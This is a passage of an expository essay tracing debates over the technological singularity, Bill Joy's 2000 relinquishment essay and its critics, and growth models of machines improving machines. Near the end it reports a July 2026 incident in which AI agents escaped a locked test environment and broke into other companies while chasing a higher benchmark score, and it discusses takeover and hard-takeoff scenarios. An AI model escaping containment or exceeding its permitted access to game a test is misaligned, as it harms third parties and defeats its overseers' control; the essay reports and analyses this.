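### Is there an opaque wall?

The main dispute was about unpredictability. Vinge had made his strongest claim in a 1995 interview with *Wired*, excerpted by Elon University, where he said he chose the word "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". He had also compared people trying to understand their successors to goldfish trying to understand people.

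Hanson answered that minds do not fall on a single scale where each is incomprehensible to those below it. A goldfish cannot understand people because it cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can use abstract thought, language and theories of computation to describe minds very different from their own. Even a fairly stupid computer program can handle almost any subject if someone explains the subject in enough detail. Hanson accepted that individuals can handle only so much complexity, but groups already understand things and run systems that no single member could. He expected the view of the future to fade gradually into a fog of possibilities, with no sharp horizon.

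Bostrom had already pointed out that people who could predict nothing would have no reason to try to steer events. He added two grounds for prediction. If several superintelligences competed, economic reasoning would explain some of their behaviour. And since people would build the first ones, they could influence what those minds valued. A superintelligence with advanced technology would then reshape the world to suit its values. Someone who knew those values could predict the general direction of events, unless the builders had made a serious mistake. Bostrom conceded that this person might still know little about the details, or about what living in such a world would feel like.

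The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned what "unpredictable" means. A prediction only has to make some outcomes more likely than others. Nobody could be certain who would win the American presidential election of 1996, but the evidence beforehand strongly favoured Bill Clinton. Physics also rules out some outcomes, since even the most intelligent machine could not send signals faster than light. The programmer Hal Finney used Vinge's kind of analogy to argue the opposite. A butterfly knows nothing of human thought, but it flies away from large animals, including people, so its simple model of the world predicts the one thing about them that matters to it.

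Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and divided his claim in two. The mild form is that progress in a superhuman world would differ in kind from past progress and be harder to know. He still found this very credible. The strong form is that people could not understand superhuman minds at all. He still favoured this view intuitively, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find Hanson's view more plausible. He imagined that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's. It would make decisions much as people do, with the help of extraordinarily good "intuition" from a vast amount of unconscious processing.

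Hanson had also asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who told others not to analyse the future, because the word "unknowable" had become "a mental block". Vinge did not exactly rebuke them, but he wrote that he enjoyed speculating about the future himself, and that such speculation would be a matter of life and death if the transition turned out to be slow.

Vinge's critics had the stronger argument. The claim that the future is "completely unknowable" covers every feature of it, so a single sound prediction refutes the claim, and physical limits allow several. The milder claim, that the products of greater minds would be harder to understand, survives because it is weak enough that few people would deny it. But without a way to measure how understandable progress is, it doesn't specify a date or a point at which a horizon begins.

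When others on the list suggested that "horizon" was a better word, Vinge agreed that it might suit people who became superhuman themselves. He still preferred "singularity", because a horizon moves with the traveller, who remains the same person. He compared the coming change to the growth of an embryo into a child, which seemed to him too large a change for the word "horizon", though he wrote that one might argue the child is simply an enhanced embryo.

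### How fast would the change come?

The philosopher Max More disputed Vinge's timing. More was confident that someone would eventually build machines with human-level intelligence, but saw no reason for superintelligence to follow quickly. He argued that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not made people much smarter. A mind that merely ran faster would still have to do experiments and wait for the results.

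More also doubted that a superintelligence would change everything within weeks. It would need money and the cooperation of people and companies that move at their own pace, and it would have to turn its ideas into physical things. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity gains became visible. He expected progress to accelerate over years or decades, in "a Surge, not a Singularity".

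Vinge hoped More was right, since a slow transition would be much safer, but he expected a very fast one. He referred More to his reply to Bostrom, part of which appears in the posts that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) exchanged on the list. People were building devices that could run simulations faster than a brain can, and Vinge thought the speed-up would have "the appearance of 'Verticality' over the human phase". This remark doesn't specify the shape of the curve, since exponential growth could also look vertical to the people living through it. If the doubling time fell from fifteen years to one week and stayed there, for example, there would be 52 doublings in the first year.

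The need for experiments, which More raised as an objection, also limits what faster thinking can achieve. If a research project takes six months of thought and six months of laboratory work, infinitely fast thought would still leave the six months of laboratory work. Vinge's argument requires simulations good enough to replace most of that work, and he did not show that they would be.

Hanson took Vinge to be claiming that progress speeds up along with the processors that do the thinking. He objected that progress had become much faster over the past hundred thousand years although human brains had not, and that computers had become much faster over the past century without much effect on the rate of progress. He also argued that a single improvement in the speed of thought would make the economy larger once, without permanently raising its growth rate.

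Finney replied that computers might still be too small a part of the world's total thinking power to matter. If their power kept growing, they would dominate the total within a few decades. Hanson accepted this as a plausible way to think about growth, but calculated that the economy would then double about every two years, which he doubted was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

One participant in the 1998 debate, the artificial intelligence writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, did propose a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. He imagined computers that do the research on faster computers. They take two years to double their speed. At the new speed the same work takes one year, then six months, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. This is a strong hyperbola, with e = 1. When Hanson criticised it, Yudkowsky answered that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback,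 not to describe a plausible course of events. Moravec wrote his equations as an interpretation of Vinge's idea.

### Two claims

On 16 September, Vinge (1998) sent the list *Singularity*, a summary that reduced his position to two claims. The first was that people would plausibly create superhuman intelligence if technical progress continued for another few years. The second was that progress would then be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Neither claim included a growth rate, and Vinge wrote that they left the form of the world afterwards completely open.

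He then listed three possibilities: a very fast transition (a "hard takeoff"), a slow one (a "soft takeoff"), and no Singularity at all. If he had to bet, he would put first a very hard takeoff that started from large networks of small computers. He ranked no Singularity second, because people might never learn to manage complex software. He ranked intelligence amplification third, tied with the gradual merging of humanity and its machines into one organism.

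Hanson had hoped to focus the debate on a specific concept and a specific analysis, but he gave up with the words "O.K. Uncle." He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge just meant that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson wrote that Vinge had dramatic opinions about when this would happen and how fast the changes would follow, but that these opinions were not part of the concept and Vinge was unwilling to defend them.

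This was a little unfair, since Vinge had given reasons for expecting a fast transition. But Hanson was right about Vinge's definition, which depends on whether the transition produces superhuman intelligence and not on how fast it happens.

### The growth patterns of 2005

Vinge discussed growth curves more directly in two sets of slides from 2005. Vinge (2005) began *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* with the warning "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated". He recommended working out several credible scenarios and watching for signs of each. He then asked what can happen to exponential growth in real life, and built a scenario on each answer.

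| Course of hardware growth | Vinge's scenario |
|---|---|
| Exponential growth, then collapse | "The Machines Stop": semiconductor technology fails everywhere at once, and civilisation, which has come to depend on it, may fail too |
| Exponential growth, then saturation | "Legacy Software Forever": engineers run out of inventiveness or cannot manage any more complexity, and programmers live with old software |
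| Exponential growth that continues | "The Technological Singularity": growth lasts at least long enough to create successors to humanity |

None of the three curves is hyperbolic. The Singularity needs only exponential growth in hardware that does not stop too soon. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* that September, Vinge also assumed that computing would keep improving exponentially for a few more decades, and asked what its most important use would be. His answer was creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans. He compared this change with the printing press, agriculture and fire, but thought the rise of humankind among the animals was perhaps the closest match.

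Vinge also knew about the hyperbolic models. His references include Johansen and Sornette's paper on finite-time singularities, with a note that it arrives at strangeness in the near future "from a very different direction". He thus treated the fitted hyperbola as a separate argument for a similar conclusion.

In the same slides, Vinge distinguished between soft and hard takeoffs. A soft takeoff would last years, and people might disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff, which he thought would be more like a natural disaster than a technological change. He hoped that intelligence amplification would let people keep up with events and perhaps keep some control over them.

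The only growth law that Vinge himself proposed describes how the Singularity might fail. He introduced it in his 1998 reply to More as "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" and repeated it in both sets of slides. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Vinge's counterpoint is that the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows only as the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness.

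Under this law, if hardware power rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000 on some scale, its base-10 logarithm rises from 3 to 6, so software becomes only twice as effective. Doubling the effectiveness again would require hardware another million times more powerful. If hardware grows exponentially, software improves linearly, so its growth rate keeps falling. Vinge did not claim that the law was true. He called his wording "a bungle" because he had not defined the effectiveness of software.

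### The future without a Singularity

Vinge (2007) examined this failure in more detail in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes thinking about the distant future. He first restated his definition of the Singularity, in which people would create, or become, creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", and later events would be as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. This was again a strong claim about unpredictability, despite what he had conceded to Hanson nine years earlier.

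In the future he then described, people never learn to write the software. Ever larger projects fail, some so badly that their owners have to abandon them. Customers stop asking for faster hardware because nobody can use it properly, so manufacturers improve it more slowly. Moore's law then ends, although no physical barrier prevents further progress. Materials research also stagnates, partly because it depended on each new generation of computers. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage improves for the longest time, so people have excellent entertainment and huge databases that they cannot fully exploit. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their old-folks' homes and asking where the Singularity was.

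This reverses the feedback that leads to an intelligence explosion. Weak software reduces the demand for hardware, and slower hardware then holds back the research that would have improved it. Vinge told this as a story and did not estimate how strong each link would be, but it shows how exponential growth could stop for economic reasons well before reaching any physical limit.

He then drew three long-term futures on charts that plotted technology against human population, without showing time. In one, the nuclear standoff between great powers returns and may end in a war that destroys civilisation. In another, a golden age, population declines peacefully and people enjoy a high standard of living for thousands of years. In the third, disasters repeatedly set civilisation back, and it recovers each time. Vinge found the cycle of disasters much more plausible than the golden age.

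Vinge still considered the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. But he stressed how little anyone knew about the catastrophes, and asked how close technology was to "giving irritable individuals the power to kill us all".

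## What did Bill Joy add?

Bill Joy turned the forecast of superhuman machines into a public warning, and proposed that people give up some kinds of research to avoid the danger. He was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems when *Wired* published his essay *Why the future doesn't need us* as its April 2000 cover story. The essay does not mention Vinge or use the word "singularity".

### The conversation that prompted the essay

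Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he and Kurzweil both spoke at a technology conference. He listened to Kurzweil argue with the philosopher John Searle in the hotel bar afterwards. Kurzweil said that technology would improve at an accelerating rate and that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle replied that this couldn't happen, because robots could not be conscious. Joy had thought of such robots as science fiction and was surprised that someone he respected expected them soon.

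Kurzweil gave Joy part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that troubled Joy most was a quotation describing a world in which machines do everything better than people. In one version, people hand over more and more decisions because the machines make better ones, until only machines can understand the system and turning them off would amount to suicide. In the other, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else. After reading the passage, Joy learned that it was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw "some merit in the reasoning".

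Joy found a similar forecast in a book by Moravec, who compared people to the marsupials of South America. Placental mammals from North America wiped out almost all of them within a few thousand years after the continents joined. Moravec thought that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live.

Joy also consulted the computer designer Danny Hillis, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Corporation. Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them, but this did not reassure Joy.

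### Machines and organisms that copy themselves

Joy worried about genetics, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and robotics because all three could produce things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control".

Joy feared a different disaster from each technology. Someone might use genetic engineering to create, by accident or on purpose, a plague that killed selected groups of people. Nanotechnology might lead to "assemblers", molecular machines that can build almost anything, including more assemblers. Drexler had warned that tough artificial bacteria of this kind could reduce all life on Earth to dust within days, an outcome known as "gray goo". Intelligent robots might make improved copies of themselves and displace humanity.

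Joy also thought that these technologies would be much harder to control than nuclear weapons. Building an atomic bomb took rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes usually needed large facilities. With the new technologies, a small group or even one person might need only knowledge, a danger he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He quoted the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction was at least 30 per cent, and Kurzweil's view that humanity had a better than even chance of surviving.

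Self-replication produces exponential rather than hyperbolic growth. If a replicator copies itself once an hour and every copy does the same, one replicator becomes more than 16 million in a day, but each doubling still takes an hour. The growth slows when the replicators run short of material.

Only the danger from robots depends on machines becoming as intelligent as people. A plague or a swarm of assemblers could destroy humanity without the superhuman intelligence that Vinge considered the essence of the Singularity.

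### Joy's forecast for computing power

Joy based his forecast on Moore's law, which he knew firsthand from helping to design three families of microprocessors. He wrote that it had correctly predicted "the exponential rate of improvement of semiconductor technology" for decades. He didn't use the word "exponential" anywhere else in the essay.

Until 1999 Joy had expected physical limits to slow this improvement from about 2010. He changed his mind because of progress in molecular electronics, in which single atoms and molecules replace conventional transistors. He now thought that engineers could "meet or exceed" the rate of Moore's law for another thirty years, and that by 2030 they would probably be able to build, in quantity, machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He had given the same figure, with the date 2029, in an October 1999 talk that appeared as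 *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000).

A millionfold increase is about twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months for thirty years. The doubling time stays constant, so Joy was assuming ordinary exponential growth. The words "or exceed" allow for faster growth, but he gave no figures for it.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. In *Promise and Peril*, his reply to Joy, Kurzweil (2000) described Moore's law as a quadrupling of computer power every two years, which would bring a billionfold increase in thirty years. In *Manifest Technology*, a newspaper article about Joy, Dixon (2000) reported that processor speed had risen from 5 to 1,000 megahertz over two decades. That is a doubling every 2.6 years, or an increase of only about 2,800-fold in thirty years. Processor speed is only one part of computing power, so Dixon's figures do not refute Joy's forecast.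 All three curves are exponential, yet after thirty years the highest is more than 300,000 times the lowest.

Kurzweil also claimed that technological change in general shows at least double exponential growth. Joy did not adopt this claim, and even double exponential growth would not reach infinity at a finite date.

Joy moved quickly from computing power to intelligence. He wrote that the coming hardware seemed to make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, but he gave no comparable reason to expect the software. This gap weakens his argument, and so does his own experience. He had spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable, had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine, and believed that people tend to overestimate their ability to design things. Vinge had at least warned that the software might lag well behind the hardware. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos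 replies to Bill Joy* quotes the MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos as making the same objection to Joy, arguing that faster chips need not become smarter, let alone start to replicate.

Joy came closest to Good's intelligence explosion when he remarked that an intelligent robot could make "evolved copies of itself". He worried that such robots would form a new species and compete with people, but he didn't argue that each generation would arrive sooner than the last. He thought the breakthrough to self-replication "could come suddenly", as the cloning of a mammal had, but a sudden discovery does not require a rising growth rate.

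### Did Joy help to originate the idea?

Joy brought the idea of a technological singularity to a wider audience and gave readers a reason to fear it. Vinge had published the idea seventeen years earlier, and Joy took his picture of intelligent machines from Kurzweil and Moravec.

Reactions to the essay arrived within hours by email, fax and phone, according to Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000), the letters page of the July issue. The editors wrote that two leading American newspapers had recognised the essay as a landmark. They also quoted *The Times* of London as reporting that people were comparing it to Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. Magazines naturally praise their own cover stories, and Dixon, who repeats the Einstein comparison, may have taken it from that letters page, which he lists among his references.

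People's actions in response are better evidence. The Los Angeles chapter of Physicians for Social Responsibility gave Joy an award, and an officer of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences wrote that it planned serious studies of the issues he had raised. Dixon reported in October 2000 that Joy was producing at least one follow-up article or talk a week. One was a speech at Harvard, and according to Castillo's *Chief Sun Scientist Worries About Technology's Effects*, Joy asked in its title whether humans were an endangered species.

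Not all of these readers were thinking about superhuman machines. Rich Gold, a manager at the research centre Xerox PARC, wrote to Wired that he worried less about robots than about genetic engineering, which he thought people should treat as about as dangerous as plutonium. Joy made the risks of new technology widely known, but readers could share his alarm without accepting the idea of the singularity or even having heard of it.

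### The atomic scientists and relinquishment

Joy used the history of the atomic bomb to show how scientists can lose control of what they are making. J. Robert Oppenheimer led the American effort because he feared that Hitler might get the bomb first. Germany's surrender removed that reason, but when some physicists suggested stopping, Oppenheimer argued for carrying on. Joy thought the work most likely continued because of momentum, since the first test was nearly ready.

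The physicists also went ahead despite an early worry that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million.

After the war, Oppenheimer worked on a plan for countries to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency. A version of it went to the United Nations in June 1946, but governments never adopted it. The Soviet Union exploded an atomic bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both it and the United States had tested hydrogen bombs. Joy concluded that an arms race is very hard to end, and that people therefore had to act before one started over the new technologies.

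Joy considered two other ways to avoid the danger. Some people proposed settling other planets, but he objected that most of humanity would stay behind and the settlers might take the danger with them. Drexler had proposed a defensive shield of nanomachines that would work like an immune system for all life on Earth. Joy replied that the shield could malfunction and attack the life it was meant to protect. He also doubted that anyone could build shields against the other technologies in time.

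The remaining option was what Joy called relinquishment, which meant holding back the technologies that were too dangerous by choosing not to seek some of the knowledge behind them. Vinge had argued that competition makes any ban futile. Joy thought countries could hold back, because the United States had already given up biological weapons unilaterally. It had reasoned that such weapons are hard to develop but easy to copy, so developing them would create new threats to itself. International treaties followed, banning biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993.

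Joy wanted inspections to check that companies and governments were complying, similar to those for biological weapons but on a far larger scale. Companies would need new protection for their trade secrets. Scientists would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report violations even if they would suffer greatly for it.

Joy's example supports a narrower policy than the one he proposed. The United States gave up a kind of weapon that had no commercial market, whereas genetics, nanotechnology and robotics promised large profits. Joy recognised this difficulty and wrote that the situation in 1945 had been simpler, because governments could separate military from commercial nuclear technology reasonably well and keep weapons research in national laboratories. He also expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy that inspections would bring.

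### Would society respond in time?

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the social researcher Paul Duguid thought Joy had left society out of his forecast. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000), they compared him to the futurists of the 1950s, who had expected a nuclear power plant in every home. Protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties had greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power. The same seemed to be happening to genetic engineering, which had looked unstoppable a year earlier but now faced consumer boycotts.

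Brown and Duguid also objected to the way futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were easy. They considered Joy's move from a small molecule that can copy itself to a species of robots an extremely large leap. They expanded the argument in *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001). They noted that as late as 1974, experts had predicted some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but the country had only about 100. They added that spectacular exponential growth does happen, as it did with the World Wide Web, but people rarely predict it, and the growth they do predict often fails to appear.

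This is a good objection to extrapolating a curve without asking who will fund, buy or vote against the technology, but it is less convincing against Joy's main fear. A few people making a plague in secret would not need the licence, customers and tolerant neighbours that something as large as a nuclear power plant needs. In their longer reply, Brown and Duguid also argued that anything that replicates is limited by the material in its physical surroundings. That rules out endless growth, but a plague could kill a great many people before it ran out of hosts.

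Brown and Duguid were more convincing about how warnings work. Thomas Malthus had predicted that population growth would lead to starvation, and H. G. Wells that technology would crush society. In their view, both men helped to prevent what they predicted, because people listened and acted. Brown and Duguid thanked Joy for a similar warning, but thought he had given too little attention to how society might respond.

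Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, made a similar point more bluntly in his letter to Wired. Joy had written that the world was entering the new century with "no brakes". Metcalfe replied that there were plenty of brakes and that he more often wondered where the gas pedals were.

### How much research to give up

Kurzweil agreed that the dangers were real. He wrote that he had helped bring them to Joy's attention, and that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought such technologies were impossible. But he opposed giving up whole fields such as nanotechnology, for three reasons. People with cancer and other diseases would lose treatments they needed. Nanotechnology came from a trend towards smaller parts throughout industry, so it was not a single project that anyone could cancel. And a ban would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people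 would have a monopoly on it. To show how closely the benefits and risks of technology are connected, Kurzweil quoted Kaczynski, at first without naming him, as he had in his book.

Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. Researchers would continue with nanotechnology but agree not to build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment. Under another rule, no replicator could carry its own instructions for replication; it would have to fetch them from a secure central server, whose operators could refuse to send them. This would not work for ordinary living things, which carry their instructions in their DNA.

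Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses, which also replicate. He estimated that the damage they did was less than a thousandth of the benefit of the computers and networks that carried them. The comparison is not very reassuring, because programmers improved their defences by learning from successive attacks, whereas humanity might not survive the first attack by a sufficiently lethal replicator. Kurzweil replied that people would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat.

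According to Kurzweil, he and Joy agreed after many discussions that technology should continue to advance, and disagreed only about the "granularity" of relinquishment. It is hard to tell how much they disagreed, because Joy never listed the research he wanted to stop.

Other critics doubted that anyone could make such a list. Dertouzos argued that people cannot agree, even with decades of hindsight, on whether cars have been good for society, so they could hardly judge future inventions in advance. This is a problem for anyone who believes in Vinge's opaque wall, because relinquishment requires some ability to foresee what a technology will do. But Joy needed less foresight than Dertouzos suggested, because he wanted to identify technologies that might cause human extinction, which is easier than weighing up all the effects of the car.

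Gregory Stock, who directed a programme on medicine and technology at UCLA, told Wired that people would never agree to give up advanced technologies without a disaster first. He thought only an intrusive worldwide dictatorship could seriously delay the technologies.

### From relinquishment to pacing

In 2000, Joy expected that the breakthrough needed to make assemblers possible would come by about 2020, but no one has built an assembler. He also forecast intelligent robots and computers a million times faster by 2030, and as of October 2026 those forecasts could still come true.

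Brown and Duguid's reassurance about machines has not held up well. They wrote in 2000 that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language skills or common sense of a five-year-old. In July 2026, the AI company OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents reached the open internet and broke into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

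The incident resembles Joy's fear of out-of-control machines, but the agents belonged to a large company, not an extreme individual. Bill Gates has since raised the other half of Joy's warning. According to International Business Times' *Bill Gates Warns AI Could Be 'Worst Source of Injustice'*, he argued in August 2026 that AI would greatly reduce the skill and resources needed for sophisticated cyberattacks, and he listed biological risks among his main concerns.

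Joy seems to have softened his position. Danaylov (2010), in *Bill Joy At TED*, presented relinquishment as Joy's conclusion "at the time" of the essay, and summed up a later talk with the headline "We Can't Pick The Future But We Can Steer It". The abstract of a more recent talk at Berkeley, which appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *Laude × CSGE*, mentions managing technology and the future of AI computing, but not relinquishment.

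A milder proposal now has support inside the AI industry. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 names by 2 August, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

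The blogger thezvi endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stressed that the signatories wanted to prepare ways of coordinating, not to slow down immediately. They wanted to be able to control how fast knowledge arrives, whereas Joy wanted to leave some of it undiscovered. Their main concern was that AI systems would speed up AI research, which is closer to Good's intelligence explosion than to Joy's self-replicating machines.

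They shared Joy's worry about competition. Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them might be better off slowing down together, but each has a reason not to slow down alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said after the July break-ins that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time "to harden around some of these new capability levels". Brown and Duguid had trusted society to adapt to new technology, but Altman was suggesting that it might need extra time.

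## Do machines that improve machines produce hyperbolic growth?

Machines that improve machines could produce hyperbolic growth, exponential growth or growth that gradually slows. The outcome depends on how much each improvement speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is. Good specified neither in his argument for an intelligence explosion, so later writers had to make their own assumptions before they could project growth.

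### Solomonoff's research community

In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed an early model, which Sandberg describes in his review. Solomonoff assumed that machines could solve problems nearly as well as humans and were already used in industry and science. He expected machine intelligence to become cheaper than human intelligence. Training the first machine might be expensive, but its owners could then copy it.

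The model follows the computer science community, counting people and machines together. Let C be its size and x the computing power that a dollar buys, both starting at 1. R is the amount spent on AI each year. The number of people stays constant, so the community grows only by adding machines:

C′ = Rx

The community's work also makes computing cheaper, at a rate proportional to its size:

x′/x = AC

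In Sandberg's example, computing power per dollar doubles every four years at the start, so A is 0.693/4, or 0.173. A community twice as large would cut the doubling time to two years.

Dividing x′ by C′ removes time from the equations, and the result is that x rises with the square of C. Substituting this into the first equation gives

C′ = A(C² − 1)/2 + R

Once C is large, the C² term outweighs the rest, and the community grows along something very close to a strong hyperbola.

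If R = 1, the community initially adds machines at a rate that would double its size in a year. The exact solution then reaches infinity after about 4.5 years, compared with 11.0 years if R = 0.1 and 21.4 years if R = 0.01. (Sandberg gives 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years, each about a tenth of a year too high.) Cutting the budget to a hundredth therefore makes the wait less than five times as long. If R = 0.01, the community grows by 29 per cent in the first ten years. It is about eight times its original size after twenty years, and reaches infinity less than a year and a half later.

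The second equation is the weakest part of the model. It assumes that doubling the community always doubles the speed of progress, however large the community is and however advanced its computers are. Researchers might get in each other's way. But even if a community a hundred times as large made progress only ten times as fast, C′ would eventually rise as C to the power 1.5, and C would still become infinite at a finite date. A more serious problem is that improvements may become harder to find.

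Solomonoff also started the clock when machines reached nearly human ability, so his equations do not predict when that will happen.

### Moravec's equations for Vinge's idea

Moravec used two quantities, "world knowledge" W and computer speed V, and chose units that removed the constants. He first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so V = exp(W). For instance, a better sorting method might halve the computation a job needs, and better circuit technology might fit twice as many components into the same space. Together they would make the computer four times as effective.

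If a fixed number of people do all the research, knowledge grows by the same amount each year and speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the research, W′ = V, and speed follows a strong hyperbola. Moravec thought it most realistic to add the two contributions together:

W′ = 1 + V

The solution is V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1), which becomes infinite at t = 0. Long before then, it is almost the same as Moore's law. Computers contribute as much as people when V = 1, at t = −0.69, which is exactly one original doubling time before V becomes infinite. If computer speed had been doubling every eighteen months, V would become infinite eighteen months after computers caught up with people as researchers.

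Moravec called the assumption V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, so the gains do not all multiply, and searching a larger store of knowledge may take more computation. He tried weaker assumptions, such as making speed the exponential of the square root or the fourth root of W, but speed still became infinite in a finite time. When he made speed proportional to knowledge, V = W, growth became exponential.

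Moravec then supposed that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, W. Total computing power then grows as W², and knowledge again becomes infinite in a finite time. This surprised him, because he had expected such a mild assumption to give slower growth.

Sandberg's review includes two cases between W and W² that have exact solutions. The table compares them with simpler cases. Knowledge and research speed both start at 1 in every row, and the first column shows how research speed depends on knowledge. All logarithms are natural.

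| Research speed | Knowledge at t = 0.5 | At t = 1 | At t = 1.5 | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Never |
| W | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | Never |
| W(1 + log W) | 1.9 | 5.6 | 32.5 | Never |
| W(1 + log² W) | 1.7 | 4.7 | 1.3 million | At t = 1.57 |
| W² | 2 | Infinite | – | At t = 1 |

The third row is double exponential growth. At t = 1 it is ahead of the fourth row, which reaches infinity soon afterwards.

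Moravec acknowledged making "maximal simplifying assumptions". World knowledge has no unit, and he chose the relation between knowledge and speed without measuring it. The table shows how much this choice matters, since squaring one logarithm is enough to create a point where growth becomes infinite. Sandberg also reports a broader objection from the researcher Hamacher that such models ignore competition, resource allocation and the difficulty of coordinating people.

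### Kurzweil's double exponential

Kurzweil called his account of the feedback "the law of accelerating returns". He regarded technology as a continuation of biological evolution, in which each stage provides better methods for creating the next. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into developing it. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil argued that a new method then takes over and growth continues.

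In Kurzweil's equations, the speed of technological progress is proportional to world knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to that speed. This gives exponential growth. Kurzweil then added computing resources N, which grow exponentially by themselves:

W′ = cNW

Here c is a constant. The growth rate of knowledge is cN, which grows exponentially, so knowledge follows a double exponential. If N doubles every two years and knowledge is now growing at 3 per cent a year, in ten years knowledge will be growing at 96 per cent a year.

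Sandberg asks why computing resources (N) should grow independently of knowledge (W). Knowledge presumably helps people build computers and enriches the economy that pays for them. If N rises as any positive power of W, however small, growth becomes hyperbolic. Kurzweil's model therefore stays finite at all times only because it leaves out part of the feedback he describes in words.

Sandberg overstates slightly when he writes that any positive feedback from knowledge would have this effect, because growth is still double exponential if N rises only with the logarithm of W. Kurzweil assumed much the same in his reply to Moravec, where he preferred a logarithm to a power.

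Kurzweil's example was the internet. He thought its value to each user rises only with the logarithm of the number of users. Going from one million users to two million would then make it about 5 per cent more valuable to each user and 2.1 times as valuable in total. Under Metcalfe's rule, a network's value is proportional to the square of its number of users, so the total would be four times as large.

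This argument is about how useful a network is to its users, and Kurzweil gave no separate reason why research speed should follow the same rule. He suggested that data might be enough to support a double exponential, and only tentatively ruled out anything faster.

### Do the tasks get harder?

Hanson raised the main objection to these models in the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea. If an engineer redesigning itself makes the easiest improvements first, later ones will be harder. Some people, he wrote, picture the engineer making itself 1 per cent smarter. They assume that greater intelligence shortens the work and that the next 1 per cent is no harder to find. On those assumptions, the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time.

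Suppose the first 1 per cent gain takes a month, and an engineer who is 1 per cent smarter works 1 per cent faster.

| How much harder each step is than the last | Result |
|---|---|
| No harder | Infinite intelligence after 101 months |
| 0.5 per cent | Infinite intelligence after 202 months |
| 1 per cent | Every step takes a month, so growth is exponential |
| 2 per cent | Steps take longer and longer, and growth is almost linear |

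These cases fit x′ = gx^p, the equation that Hakenes and Irmen tested. Here g is a constant and p measures the returns to research. Growth is hyperbolic if p is above 1 and exponential if p is 1. If p is below 1, the growth rate falls over time. In the table, p is 2, 1.5, 1 and roughly 0.

The rising difficulty Hanson points to also removes the infinite point from Solomonoff's model, but only if each doubling of computing power per dollar takes at least twice as much research as the one before. If the research needed per doubling grows more slowly than that, the model still reaches infinity, but later.

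Hanson gave several examples of rising difficulty. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so each extra year of study eventually adds less. Factory workers improve more and more slowly with practice. Average scores on intelligence tests had risen for a century, but at a steady pace. Computers had helped engineers design better chips for decades, yet Moore's law had not accelerated because, he wrote, "while engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder."

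These examples make it hard to believe that difficulty stays constant, but they are weaker evidence about a world in which machines do all the research. A student's learning does not create more students. Better chips helped chip designers but did not add new designers who could do the whole job. If they had, research effort would have grown faster and might have outpaced the difficulty.

### Is designing machines like playing chess?

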